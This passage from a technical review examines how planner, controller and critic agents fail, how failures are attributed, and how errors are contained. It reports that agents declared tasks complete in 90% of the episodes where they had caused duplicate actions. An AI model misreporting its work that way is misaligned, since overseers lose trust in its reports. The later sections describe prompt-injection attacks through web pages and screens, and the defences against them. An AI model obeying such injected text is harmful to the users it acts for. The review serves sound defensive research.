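| Critic can order a retry but not a new plan | 40% |
| No critic | 10% |

The drop from 65% to 10% overstates the value of catching errors, because the critic also determines when a step is finished. Without it, the robot has no reliable signal for when to stop reaching for a can and start moving to the bin. The middle row is a cleaner comparison because that version has the critic and can repeat a failed movement. The 25-point gap between it and the full system comes from making a new plan after a failure.

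After a mistaken rejection, the robot usually only has to repeat a movement, whereas the question-answering agents described earlier sometimes lost a correct answer. Checking still adds time, however, and calls to the planner's and critic's models took about half the running time of successful trials.

The robot's critic made fewer false acceptances than false rejections, but Liu and colleagues found the false acceptances much more harmful. In one run, the critic accepted the robot's position as close enough to a can that was slightly out of reach. The robot could not complete the next step and kept grasping at the air until it ran out of retries. The critic can detect that later failure and trigger a new plan, but only after the robot has wasted those attempts.

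Even a step that the critic correctly accepts can cause the next one to fail. In another run, the robot picked up the can as instructed, and the critic correctly accepted the step. But the robot's arm was left raised and turned away from the bin, and the next skill couldn't drop the can in from that position.

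## Finding which role caused a failed run

A run often fails visibly at a later step than the one that caused the failure, as with the robot's raised arm. In a customer-service run, a wrong label produces no error message and the controller's tool calls may all succeed, so the first visible sign of trouble may be a correct rejection by the critic.

Failed runs also tend to contain several mistakes. In *AgentRx*, annotators marked every failure in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and run code. They found 295 failures, almost seven per run. To fix the system, an engineer needs to know which of these caused the run to fail.

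### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, a different team from the retail study's, give a definition that several later methods have adopted. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. To test an action, replace it with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later steps to fit. The action is a decisive error if:

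*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(corrected run) = 0

If several actions meet this condition, the earliest one gets the blame.

Suppose the planner labels the lamp request a return. The controller follows the plan, except that it rereads the order one extra time. The customer says "yes" without noticing that the message describes a refund. The critic compares the result with the customer's original words and rejects it.

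| Action | Would correcting it alone have saved the run? |
|---|---|
| Planner labels the request "return" | Yes |
| Controller rereads the order | No, because the extra read changed nothing |
| Controller makes the return | Yes, if it had made the exchange instead |
| Critic rejects the result | No, because accepting it would not send the white lamp |

The run has two decisive errors, and the rule attributes the failure to the planner because it acted first. This will happen often, because the planner works at the start and the rule selects the earliest error whenever more than one correction would have saved the run. It attributes the failure to a critic at the end only if no earlier correction would have been enough.

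The earliest error is a sensible place to look for the origin of a problem, but a safeguard may work better later in the run. A check just before the refund would have caught this wrong label, as well as a controller that called the return function despite a correct label.

### Where the definition runs into trouble

Some failed runs have no decisive error. Suppose the controller's extra step had been to change the customer's default address. Correcting only the label would leave the wrong address in the database, and correcting only the address would leave the refund. Either mistake is enough to make the run fail, so under the formula neither counts as the cause.

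*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) fills this gap with a rule for joint errors, which attributes the failure to the action whose correction would reduce it most. Its example is a question about a missing character in a computer program. At step 8, a web-browsing agent returns incomplete definitions, and at step 9 the orchestrator passes them on. At step 12, an assistant makes up a solution from them, and the team gives the wrong answer. DCFA attributes the failure to step 12, the last of the three mistakes, because correcting either earlier step would have helped less.

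The correction is also hypothetical, because the experts who labelled the Who&When runs judged what would have happened and didn't rerun anything. A single rerun wouldn't be enough to confirm their judgment, since agents sometimes pass or fail the same task by chance.

Whether an error counts as decisive also depends on how much of the imagined run the correction may repair. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this would also repair the changed address, so the wrong label would be decisive after all. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the rest of the run continue from the corrected step, so a later, unrelated mistake can still occur.

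False rejections cause a different problem, because the definition applies only to failed runs. Suppose the label is right, the exchange goes through and the critic wrongly rejects it. If the test checks only the database, the run counts as a success and nobody looks for a cause. If the shop counts every rejected run as a failure, the run enters the failure log with no record that the controller's work was correct, and a judge who trusts the critic's verdict will look for a fault in the exchange. To prevent this, the log has to store the verdict separately from an independent check of the order.

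### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues applied the definition in Who&When, a set of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. Of the failures, 58 come from Magentic-One and 126 from teams of agents that a program assembled for each question. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the failures, nearly half an hour per failure. Before discussing the labels, they were unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

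The annotation guidelines don't quite match the formula. Under the guidelines, the expert first chooses the agent that made the most serious mistake, then chooses one of that agent's steps. In the lamp run, an expert who thought the refund more serious than the label would blame the controller, but under the formula the planner is at fault. The expert must also name an agent even when none made an obvious mistake, which is risky for a run that failed only because of a false rejection.

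The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the agent and the step that caused the failure. It either read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it saw an error, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error. The table averages the results over both groups of runs, with and without access to the correct answer.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
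| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The study's best scores, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, therefore come from different methods. Seeing the whole log helps the judge compare agents but makes a single step harder to pinpoint. Reading step by step has the opposite weakness, because the judge stops at the first apparent error without knowing whether a later step corrected it. On the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

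### Giving the judge better evidence

*AgentRx* gives the judge a list of broken rules. It first converts the log to a standard format, then writes rules from the tool specifications, the store policy if there is one, and the run so far. Each rule has a guard, which determines whether the rule applies to a step, and an assertion, which the step passes or fails. For the lamp, the guard could be "this step calls the exchange function" and the assertion could be "the customer has already said yes".

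Code checks the rules that concern exact values, and a language model checks the rest. In one retail run, the agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, and code recounted them from the tool's output to check the number. The judge receives every violation with its evidence, along with a checklist of nine possible causes, and names one step and one cause.

The judge looks for the earliest failure from which the agent didn't recover, which can differ from the step labeled in Who&When. In one Magentic-One run, the Who&When experts blamed a step that the orchestrator later got around by switching from its web agent to its file agent. The AgentRx annotators blamed a later step, where the orchestrator relied on a file path it had made up.

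The paper also calls this the first "unrecoverable" failure, which isn't quite the same thing. The planner's label was the first failure from which the lamp run didn't recover, but the planner could have corrected it at any time before the refund, which was the first unrecoverable failure.

The AgentRx benchmark has 170 failed runs. On a sample of 30, the annotators agreed closely on the causes (a kappa of 0.89). The table shows how often GPT-5 found the right step.

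| Runs | GPT-5 alone | Best AgentRx setting |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail (39) | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash, which handles cloud outages (42) | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One (44) | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixture of nine other sources (45) | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The paper's headline result is an average improvement of 75% over an adapted version of the Who&When method. The gain over the same model without the extra evidence is much smaller, at 2 to 13 percentage points. Even these figures slightly overstate the gain, because the best setting differs between groups of runs. Flash is easy because its runs have a median of only three steps.

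Evidence can also point to a symptom rather than the cause. In another Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety block at step 51, which was a real violation but came long after the run had gone wrong.

### Graphs, imagined corrections and filters

Three other methods from 2026 try to separate causes from symptoms by tracing how one step affects another.

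DCFA lists suspicious steps and draws a graph of how they depend on each other. It adds an arrow between two steps only if a language model judges that the later one wouldn't have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about. The model then picks a suspect and writes a corrected version of the run. To score step *i*, it joins the corrected steps up to *i* to the original steps after *i*, predicts the final answer and measures its similarity to the correct one:

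gain from step *i* = similarity with steps 1 to *i* corrected − similarity with steps 1 to *i* − 1 corrected

DCFA compares the gains of the suspect's neighbours in the graph before it makes a final choice. The gains can favour late steps because the corrections accumulate. If an answer improves only when two mistakes are both corrected, the second correction gets the whole gain.

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces the information used there back to its sources. It then works forward, marking where an error entered, spread, changed or disappeared. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges which correction would have prevented the failure. Removing the search for loops lowered step accuracy on the program-built teams from 50.0%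 to 33.3%.

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoTrace, which shortens the log before a judge reads it. A small neural network learns from successful runs what normal steps look like. It keeps the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run, along with the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls. With this filter, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44.6% to 62.5% in identifying the agent responsible for the failure and from 16.3% to 29.9% in identifying the step.

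All three teams tested their methods on Who&When. The table gives the percentage of runs each method got right. The score for *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, an earlier graph method, comes from Liao and colleagues.

| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Program-built teams: agent | Program-built teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log, GPT-4o (2025) | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
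| One step at a time, GPT-4o (2025) | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| DCFA, DeepSeek-R1-671B | not reported | 22.4 | not reported | 53.2 |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| DuoTrace with the judge CORRECT, Qwen3.5-plus | 72.4 | 31.0 | 72.2 | 58.7 |

Over all 184 runs, DuoTrace with CORRECT, an existing LLM-based method, finds the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the right step in 50.0%. That is a large improvement in about a year, and stronger judges than those in the table may do better still. On the Magentic-One runs, EMFA and DuoTrace differ in step accuracy by a single run. Unlike EMFA, DCFA also uses the correct answer to the question, which a live system would not have.

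Methods may have improved partly by learning how the annotators assign blame. EMFA contains rules for dividing responsibility, for example between the planner and the agent that carries out the plan. Such rules help on a benchmark whose annotators divided responsibility the same way, but a company might divide it differently. The Magentic-One runs also don't test whether a method recognises a false rejection, because that team of agents has no separate critic.

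### What a failure count includes

Other studies count types of failure across many runs. The best known, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), introduced MAST, a list of 14 failure modes. Experts developed the list by reading about 150 traces, and refined the definitions until three annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88). OpenAI's o1 then labelled 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. It agreed with human labels less closely than the annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.77).

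Four of the modes come closest to the failures of the three roles.

| MAST failure mode | Share | Definition in brief | Role that could be at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | Breaks the task's requirements or constraints | Planner or controller |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | Departs from the intended objective | Planner or controller |
| Mismatch of reasoning and action | 13.2% | Acts differently from its own reasoning | Usually controller |
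| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | Fails to validate or cross-check adequately | Critic |

The 14 shares add up to 100%, so each is a share of all the failures the annotator recorded, not of runs. The last row therefore doesn't mean that critics made mistakes in 9.1% of cases.

None of MAST's definitions mentions the rejection of correct work (false rejection). "Incorrect verification" refers to checks that are too weak and let errors through (false acceptance). An annotator could stretch it to include false rejection, but if the system then redid finished work, they might instead label the failure "step repetition", the most common mode at 15.7%. MAST therefore gives no usable rate for false rejection.

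A MAST label doesn't show that the labeled mistake caused a failure. In MetaGPT, a system that writes software, incorrect verification occurred in 16.7% of successful examples and 27.8% of failed ones. Disobeying the task specification was more common in successful examples (33.3%) than in failed ones (16.7%).

The models are old as well. Most of the traces come from the GPT-4 series and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 200 come from CodeLlama-7B, which is far weaker. The definitions are still useful, but the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

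Cemri and colleagues also tested some of their diagnoses by changing the systems. In ChatDev, which simulates a software company, the agent playing the product chief sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. They rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a discussion and reviewers checked for special cases. The success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. In another version, the work went back for revision until the technology chief confirmed that it satisfied every review, and the success rate reached 40.6%, or 13 tasks compared with the original 8. With so few tasks, the size of the gain is uncertain.

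On maths problems, a prompt with a verification section raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.8% to 89.8%. Dividing the work among a solver, a programmer and a verifier gave GPT-4 no clear gain, although it helped GPT-4o. Experiments like these are better evidence than labels, but a successful repair doesn't show which role was at fault, because a stricter critic can raise the success rate by catching the planner's mistakes.

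In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Lu, Li and Huo (2025) ran three agent frameworks with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 34 tasks, and 104 of the 204 runs failed. The researchers identified 19 causes and grouped them into planning, execution and response generation phases. The first two phases correspond fairly well to the planner and the controller. Response generation doesn't correspond to the critic, because it covers lost context, badly formatted answers and running out of attempts.

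In one of Lu and colleagues' cases, the phase label doesn't show what caused the failure. An agent looked up a column by name and got an error because the name contained an extra space. It tried another approach, got an empty result and kept going until it reached the limit on attempts. Lu and colleagues list this failure under response generation, where the run ended, but the decisive-error rule would probably place it in execution, where the trouble began.

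Developers' issue reports provide a different measure. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 projects and kept the 944 that concerned multi-agent problems. The largest category was orchestration and execution, at 22.0%, followed by memory and state, at 14.7%. Feature requests made up 13.2%, so not every issue was a failure.

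"Orchestration" in that study doesn't mean the planner's judgement. In one report, a sequence of agents stopped after the first, which is a fault in the surrounding code. Developers are likely to report a program that hangs or crashes, but a refund that goes through smoothly when the customer wanted an exchange would rarely lead to a bug report. Wrong labels may therefore be badly undercounted.

### Which role fails most often

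The role at fault varies from system to system, so the planner's share of failures in one system is a poor guide to its share in another. *EAGER* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined failed runs from three systems and found that errors in breaking down the task caused 34.5% of failures in a coding team built with AutoGen. Such errors caused none of the failures in SWE-Agent, which also writes code, or in RCLAgent, which mostly failed by missing important traces or querying metrics wrongly.

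Comparing two roles within one set of runs is sounder, provided the same people applied the same rule to both. The AgentRx benchmark allows this comparison for planners and controllers. The table gives the share of failed runs with each main cause.

| Runs | Misread the user's goal | Lacked information from the user | Broke the plan or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 15.4% | 33.3% | 20.5% |
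| Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 23.8% |
| Magentic-One | 9.1% | 0% | 18.2% |
| Mixture of nine other sources | 6.7% | 0% | 33.3% |

Breaking the plan or instructions was more common than misreading the goal in all four groups, with totals of about 41 and 13 runs. Blaming the earliest unrecovered failure tends to inflate the planner's share of failures, so the low share found here is fairly convincing. But the controller's column is somewhat too broad, because it includes violations of store policy as well as departures from a plan.

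The ranking can change depending on which role is blamed for the failures in the middle column. The planner's share of the retail failures is 15.4% if the user should have supplied the missing information, but rises to 48.7%, more than twice the controller's, if the planner should have asked for it. The right choice depends on what the shop expects its planner to do, which can't be determined from the traces.

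Figures from different studies shouldn't be ranked together because they measure different things. The planner's share of 4% to 6% in Multi² counts bad sub-goals in a household game. In ConPAct, 85% of failed runs had a contradiction between roles, but such contradictions also occur in runs where they do no harm. MAST's shares differ again because one run can contribute several labels.

Automatic judges add their own bias. On the retail runs, AgentRx's judge recognised a misread goal in only 5.6% of its attempts when it had the checklist but no list of violations. It often classified these failures as broken instructions instead. With the list of violations, it recognised 61.1%. A team that relied on the judge without that list would conclude that its planner hardly ever misreads a request.

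Even if a judge is equally accurate for both roles, its mistakes distort the totals. Suppose the planner causes 10 of 100 failures and the controller causes the other 90. A judge that identifies the right role 72% of the time would attribute 7.2 of the planner's failures and 25.2 of the controller's to the planner, or about 32 in all. The controller would still rank first, but the planner's apparent share would triple. A team can correct for this by labeling a sample of runs by hand and measuring how often the judge confuses the two roles.

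Neither these rankings nor AgentRx's nine causes include the critic's false rejections. A team has to look at its successful runs too to count them.

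## Containing errors with checks, permissions, rollback and escalation

Containment limits the harm from errors that no role detects and from the critic's rejections of correct work. Clarifying questions, plan reminders and tests of the critic make errors rarer, but some will always remain. In the lamp run, containment should prevent a wrong label from causing a refund, stop an unplanned step from affecting the order, and ensure that a false rejection causes only a short delay.

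### Keeping the customer's words with the label

The lowest-overhead design limits the damage from wrong labels by having the harness copy the customer's message, word for word, into the critic's input next to the label. In the earlier calculation, a critic that read the message released fewer than half as many unwanted refunds as one that read only the label.

Few experiments isolate this effect. Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, describe a robot whose critic reads the user's original goal and the log of the run. They added the critic because the model that planned and acted sometimes explained how to do a task without moving the robot. When that happens, the critic can instruct the model to continue. They report demonstrations but no success rates, so their evidence can't show how often the critic helped.

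Checking each step against the plan is no substitute for a comparison with the customer's words. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) describe a question about an explorer's son, which their system split into four lookups. The second lookup returned the wrong person, and the third built on that mistake. Both answers passed their own checks because each was of the right type and appeared in a source document. In the shop, finding the order, checking eligibility and issuing a refund would likewise each pass even if the label were wrong. The comparison with the customer's words should come before the first state-changing action, because after the refund it is too late to prevent the error.

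Giving the request to the controller as well has drawbacks. VeriMAP withholds it so that cheap models can handle the work, and a controller that reads about the customer's new flat may change the address without being told to. The critic needs the full request more than the controller does.

### Permissions for each step

A controller often has access to every tool throughout a run, so a wrong call can change an order at any point. Per-step permissions limit this risk. The plan lists the tools each step may use, and the harness refuses other calls. In the lamp example, steps 1 to 3 would allow reads, steps 4 and 6 would allow only messages, and step 5 would allow the exchange function.

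Refusing every unlisted call would also block harmless reads, such as rereading the order. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) avoids this by sorting the tools in advance. Of the 69 tools in its tests, 44 only read the user's own data, and the system always allows those. It audits the 24 tools that write or act on the outside world and one that fetches web pages, since a web request can send data out. A reasoning model then re-examines each flagged call, because plans tend to omit tools that a legitimate run needs.

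*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) adds a condition that suits step 4. Each tool has a risk level and a list of facts that must be on record before the agent can see the tool. The list is empty for tools that only read data. For the exchange function, it could contain "the customer agreed to this exchange", which adds the consent check that the function itself lacks. This check fails if the record is wrong. For example, if a language model mistakenly records "fine, whatever is quickest" as agreement, the agent gets access to the exchange function anyway.

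Strict permissions also need a formal way to replan, or every unexpected problem ends the run. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) built one in *Kaer*. When a step fails, the controller picks the reason from a fixed list, such as a missing input or constraints that no result can satisfy. The planner can then repeat, change, reassign, add or remove steps, but it can't alter finished ones. The new plan has to pass the same permission checks as the old one. Any tool outside the user's original permissions needs the user's approval. After a fixed number of failures, the task ends without an output.

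The list mainly defends against tampering by keeping the controllers' free text away from the planner, but it also blocks useful facts. If the white lamp were sold out, the planner would be told that nothing meets the constraints, but not that a cream lamp is in stock.

Mallick and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks with obstacles that appear only during the run, repeating each task five times. With GPT-5.6-sol, Kaer completed 64.3% of runs, compared with 74.3% for a version with free-text reports and 91.4% for Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply. With GPT-5.6-terra, the free-text version did slightly worse than Kaer (60.0% against 65.7%), so the effect of the list by itself is uncertain. In one task, the first plan left out some sources of customer complaints. Every step reported success, and Kaer replans only after a reported failure, so the omission stayed in the plan.

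Permissions leave two gaps in the lamp run. Kaer's gateway doesn't inspect the values in an allowed call, so step 5 could still swap the lamp for a black one. The harness also enforces whatever plan it has. If the label is "return", it allows the refund and blocks the exchange, even when a controller that has read the message correctly requests the exchange.

### Making a second attempt safe

A false rejection is dangerous when the system responds by repeating an action that has already happened. Lost network messages create the same problem. If the refund function times out, the refund may have failed, may have gone through or may still be in progress, and the agent sees the same error in all three cases.

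*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how agents handle retries in 25,930 simulated episodes. The usual precaution is to check whether the action took effect before retrying. The alternative is an idempotency key, a code sent with the request. The server acts on each key at most once, so a retry with the same key can't create a second refund. The table shows how often four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-sol, duplicated an action.

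| What happened to the first request | Usual tools, few of which accept keys | Keys available on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| Carried out, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Still in progress when the agent stopped waiting | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch carried out | 25% | 0% |
| Delivered twice by the network | 74% | 7% |

Checking before retrying works well if the result is already visible. Six of the strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of cases where only the reply was lost. But if the first request is still in progress, the check finds nothing and the retry creates a duplicate. Li proves that no policy of checking and retrying can rule this out without a known limit on how long a request may take. When delays varied widely, waiting an hour before checking completed the task without duplicates in 84% of episodes,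 and episodes took 50 simulated minutes on average. Keys attached by the harness raised the success rate to 94% and cut the average time to a minute and a half.

None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, so the harness should assign keys itself. The agents also can't be relied on to report duplicates, since they declared the task complete in 90% of the episodes in which they caused one.

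Idempotency keys prevent duplicate writes only if the server recognises them. In *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), two small Llama models attached keys to every write, but only three of the 12 test workflows used services that recognised them. Recovery was perfect on those three. Over all 12, duplicates fell only from 53% of trials to 45%. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking first, then retrying with a key.

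The store also has to decide what to build each idempotency key from. If the harness uses the attempt number, a refund repeated after a false rejection gets a new key and goes through. A key built from the customer's request, the order, the item and the type of action stays the same, so the repeat is blocked. But if a rejection leads the planner to change "exchange" to "return", the type of action changes and so does the key. Only the store's limit of one return or exchange per order then blocks the second action.

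Rollback gives only limited protection. A checkpoint saves the agent's state so that a run can resume from an earlier point, but restoring it doesn't reverse actions such as issuing a refund. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once. The documentation of one of them, Google's ADK, warns that rewinding can't undo effects outside the agent.

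Actions in the outside world need compensation instead. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces this idea to sagas, a database technique that splits a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with an operation that reverses it. It warns against letting a language model choose the reversing operation and its inputs, since the model can get both wrong. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether they can be compensated fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. A card refund probably belongs in the middle group, because the shop can ask for the money back but the customer may have spent it.

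The best result for this approach comes from *Atomix* (2026), which combines retries, compensation and protection against duplicates. On 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, with faults injected at a rate of 0.30, it finished 57% with no leftover effects, while six alternatives did so for 0% to 7%. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that researchers often design rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well they recover. All such mechanisms depend on something detecting the error, which doesn't happen when a wrong label makes a refund look correct.

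### Retry limits and a third verdict

A critic that keeps rejecting correct work can trap a run in a loop, so most systems limit the number of attempts. The system's response on reaching that limit matters more than how many attempts it allows.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with UndoBench's, tested a planner, an actor and a verifier on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. The verifier checked each action before it ran and gave the actor up to three attempts. If it rejected all three, the system carried out the last proposal anyway. The researchers chose this rule to keep the test moving and counted any resulting violations. A shop that used the same rule would issue refunds its verifier had rejected three times.

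The verifier with access to the store's policy blocked actions in up to 94% of episodes. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking the policy, and the extra checking at least doubled token use. Blocking a bad action doesn't give the agent a good one, and at best 21% of episodes ended in success after a block. The models were small (GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B), and stronger ones would surely do better.

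A better rule adds a third verdict, "cannot tell", and hands those cases to a person. This limits the harm from a critic that lacks evidence and gives the controller a stopping point. VReAct applies the same principle without involving a person, declining to answer when its attempts run out and naming the check that failed.

Afoud and Wu's pilot tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on five questions that each need four facts. Without checks, the agent answered none in ten runs. It either reached its limit of 12 steps or, with the limit removed, kept calling the same tool until the provider cut it off. With checks and no planner, it answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined in the other two. The second run of each question repeated the first exactly, so the eight correct runs cover only four of the five questions.

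The checks may not explain the improvement, because the improved version also blocked repeats of the same tool call, and that restriction alone could have prevented the endless loops. No version gave a confident wrong answer in any of the pilot's 47 runs, so the pilot can't show whether the checks would catch one.

Lima and colleagues apply a similar limit to their robot. Its critic stops the run after a reasonable best effort if the goal is impossible, the robot is blocked or the next step needs the user's consent, and it reports the cause. A language model determines what counts as reasonable, so the limit is more flexible than a fixed number of attempts but harder to test.

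Li's experiments offer some evidence for escalating cases to a human. When a service gave no way to check whether an action had worked, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of episodes and duplicated the action in 13%. When they could check, they relied on the check and duplicated the action in 28% to 31% of episodes. The simulated operator always knew the truth and answered within 15 minutes, which is optimistic for a shop on a Saturday. A real employee would need the customer's message, the plan, the current order and the critic's reason, and the shop would have to pay for the employee's time. The break-even loss can be used to decide when escalation is worth that expense.

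### Rules instead of a model's opinion

Ordinary code can apply an exact rule more consistently than a model can, and with less compute. Such rules can limit errors by the planner, controller and critic, since code can check a plan, a tool call or a result.

In the VReAct pilot, rule-based checks made 24 rejections, eight of which led to a different answer that then passed. Model-based checks made three rejections, one of which led to a different answer that passed. In another check, the model judged its own plans and rejected all five, mostly because they didn't guarantee that one lookup would match another, which no plan could guarantee. These rejections helped by accident, because the system then worked without a plan, and among the runs with checks, 12 of 15 succeeded without a plan, compared with 1 of 12 with one. A model did catch an answer that was just a blank placeholder, but a rule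 to catch that mistake took three lines of code.

Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) report an early example in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*. GPT-4-Turbo planned trips for 180 travel requests, and programs checked the budget, room type, transport and other constraints. Whenever a check failed, the model received the reason and tried again, for up to ten rounds. The share of plans that met every constraint rose from 4.4% to 20.6%. These figures are now dated. The critics also had little room for false rejections because they applied the same rules that the benchmark used for grading, an advantage most live systems lack. The remaining requests failed because the model couldn't fix the plan within ten rounds. A system with escalation as a third verdict could have passed them to a travel agent.

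Rule-based checks also reject valid commands when their information is incomplete. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested such checks on 9,930 computer commands, of which 1,986 were valid. Checking each command's syntax and whether its program existed caught half of the invalid commands and rejected none of the valid ones. Adding a check on the command's options caught 95.8% of invalid commands but rejected 10.0% of valid ones, always because the program's help text had not yielded a complete list of options. Skipping the most ambiguous kind of option reduced false rejections to 7.0% and caught just as many errors. The errors were artificial, so the rates may differ for agents' real mistakes.

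Refusing a valid action wastes one attempt, but a silent failure, where the action takes effect in the wrong place and returns no error, can do much more harm. Althoubi shows the trade-off with edits to program files that had changed since the agent read them. When the file had shifted by one line, edits that used line numbers went to the wrong place 99.1% of the time. A loose search for similar code put 97.7% of single edits in the right place and 2.3% silently in the wrong one. A guard that refused unclear matches made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of the single edits.

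The shop can apply the same lesson to its tool calls by including the item number, product and colour. Such a call will fail if these details don't match, whereas a call to exchange "the second item" may change the wrong thing if the order has been updated. This check can't determine whether the customer wanted an exchange. Althoubi's guards have the same limit, since they test only whether an action can run as written.

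### When outside text causes the error

Text from a web page or an email can also change a label, a plan or a verdict, sometimes because someone wrote it to do that. A model reads instructions and data as one stream of text and can mistake one for the other. Telling the model to be careful makes this less likely but doesn't reliably prevent it.

The plan-then-execute pattern that Del Rosario and colleagues recommend fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside text, so the text can't add steps. CaMeL, a design that several later systems build on, goes further by using two models. One has the tools and writes the plan from the user's request. The other reads outside text but has no tools and can only return values. The system tracks where each value came from and blocks consequential actions that depend on untrusted values.

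In *SPA* (2026), an agent with a plan fixed in advance completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, and attackers succeeded in four of 949 attempts. Adding value tracking stopped those four attacks too, but ordinary task success fell to 29.0%, because about half of all runs ended when a plan tried to use outside information in a protected action. That drop is hard to justify for stopping the last 0.4% of attacks, unless the action is something like a bank transfer.

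In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, where trusted buttons and strangers' comments appear side by side. They compared an unprotected agent with CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for this setting, and with their own SA-CUA. SA-CUA hides untrusted parts of the screen from the planning model and lets it act on an outside value only if the value matches an independent source, such as the user's contact book. The table gives the results with GPT-5.6-Luna as planner.

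| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Ordinary desktop tasks completed | Ordinary website tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 38.5% | 98.5% | 58.3% | 91.9% |
| CaMeL-CUA | 0% | 27.7% | 8.3% | 19.2% |
| SA-CUA | 0% | 81.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |

The first two columns come from 65 tasks on forum, file-sharing and chat sites, and the others from 36 and 99 tasks without attacks.

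CaMeL-CUA fails mainly because it writes its plan before it sees the screen. It completed 64.0% of the attacked tasks whose instructions spelled out every value, 7.7% of those that only described the value, and none of those that left it open. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which introduced the design, also found that weaker planners leave out the fallback steps for unexpected screens, and errors then cascade.

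SA-CUA, by contrast, hid about 62% of the trusted items on a set of labelled screens, so the agent could often roughly identify the button it needed but ran out of turns before finding it. Its rules make some tasks impossible, such as one where the user asked it to pay a shop whose account number appeared only on an untrusted page, so there was nothing to check the number against. SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching.

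Asking the user to approve each doubtful value would let the agent complete some of these tasks, but Seip and colleagues warn that people who see many such requests start approving them without reading them. Better models may reduce the need. In a small test of ten hard attacks, Claude Opus 5 with its provider's standard safeguards resisted all ten and completed every task, while two attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. Ten tests can't replace a guarantee, but they suggest that a shop answering questions about opening hours needn't give up half its successful runs to get one.

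Kaer compromises by restricting only what reaches the planner after a failure. With GPT-5.6-sol, it blocked 92.3% of attacks, compared with 35.0% for Magentic-One. Most of the successful attacks came through the output of steps that had reported success. When the attacker always used that route, adding a model to check those outputs raised the share blocked from about 87% to 96.8%, so evidently permissions should still be combined with a critic. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that improving a system's layout could recover only part of the lost task success.

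None of this protects against the planner's own mistakes. The system in *APEX* (2026) fixes a contract of permitted effects before the agent reads outside text, and it misstated the contract in 0.6% of cases. The paper argues that such an error blocks legitimate work but doesn't allow harm. That holds for attacks but not for the lamp, where a contract that specifies "return" blocks the exchange and permits the refund. A fixed plan can also pass on a wrong value. In a test described in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026), a model chose an address partway through the run, and the already complete plan used it without further checks.

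### The lamp run with every safeguard in place

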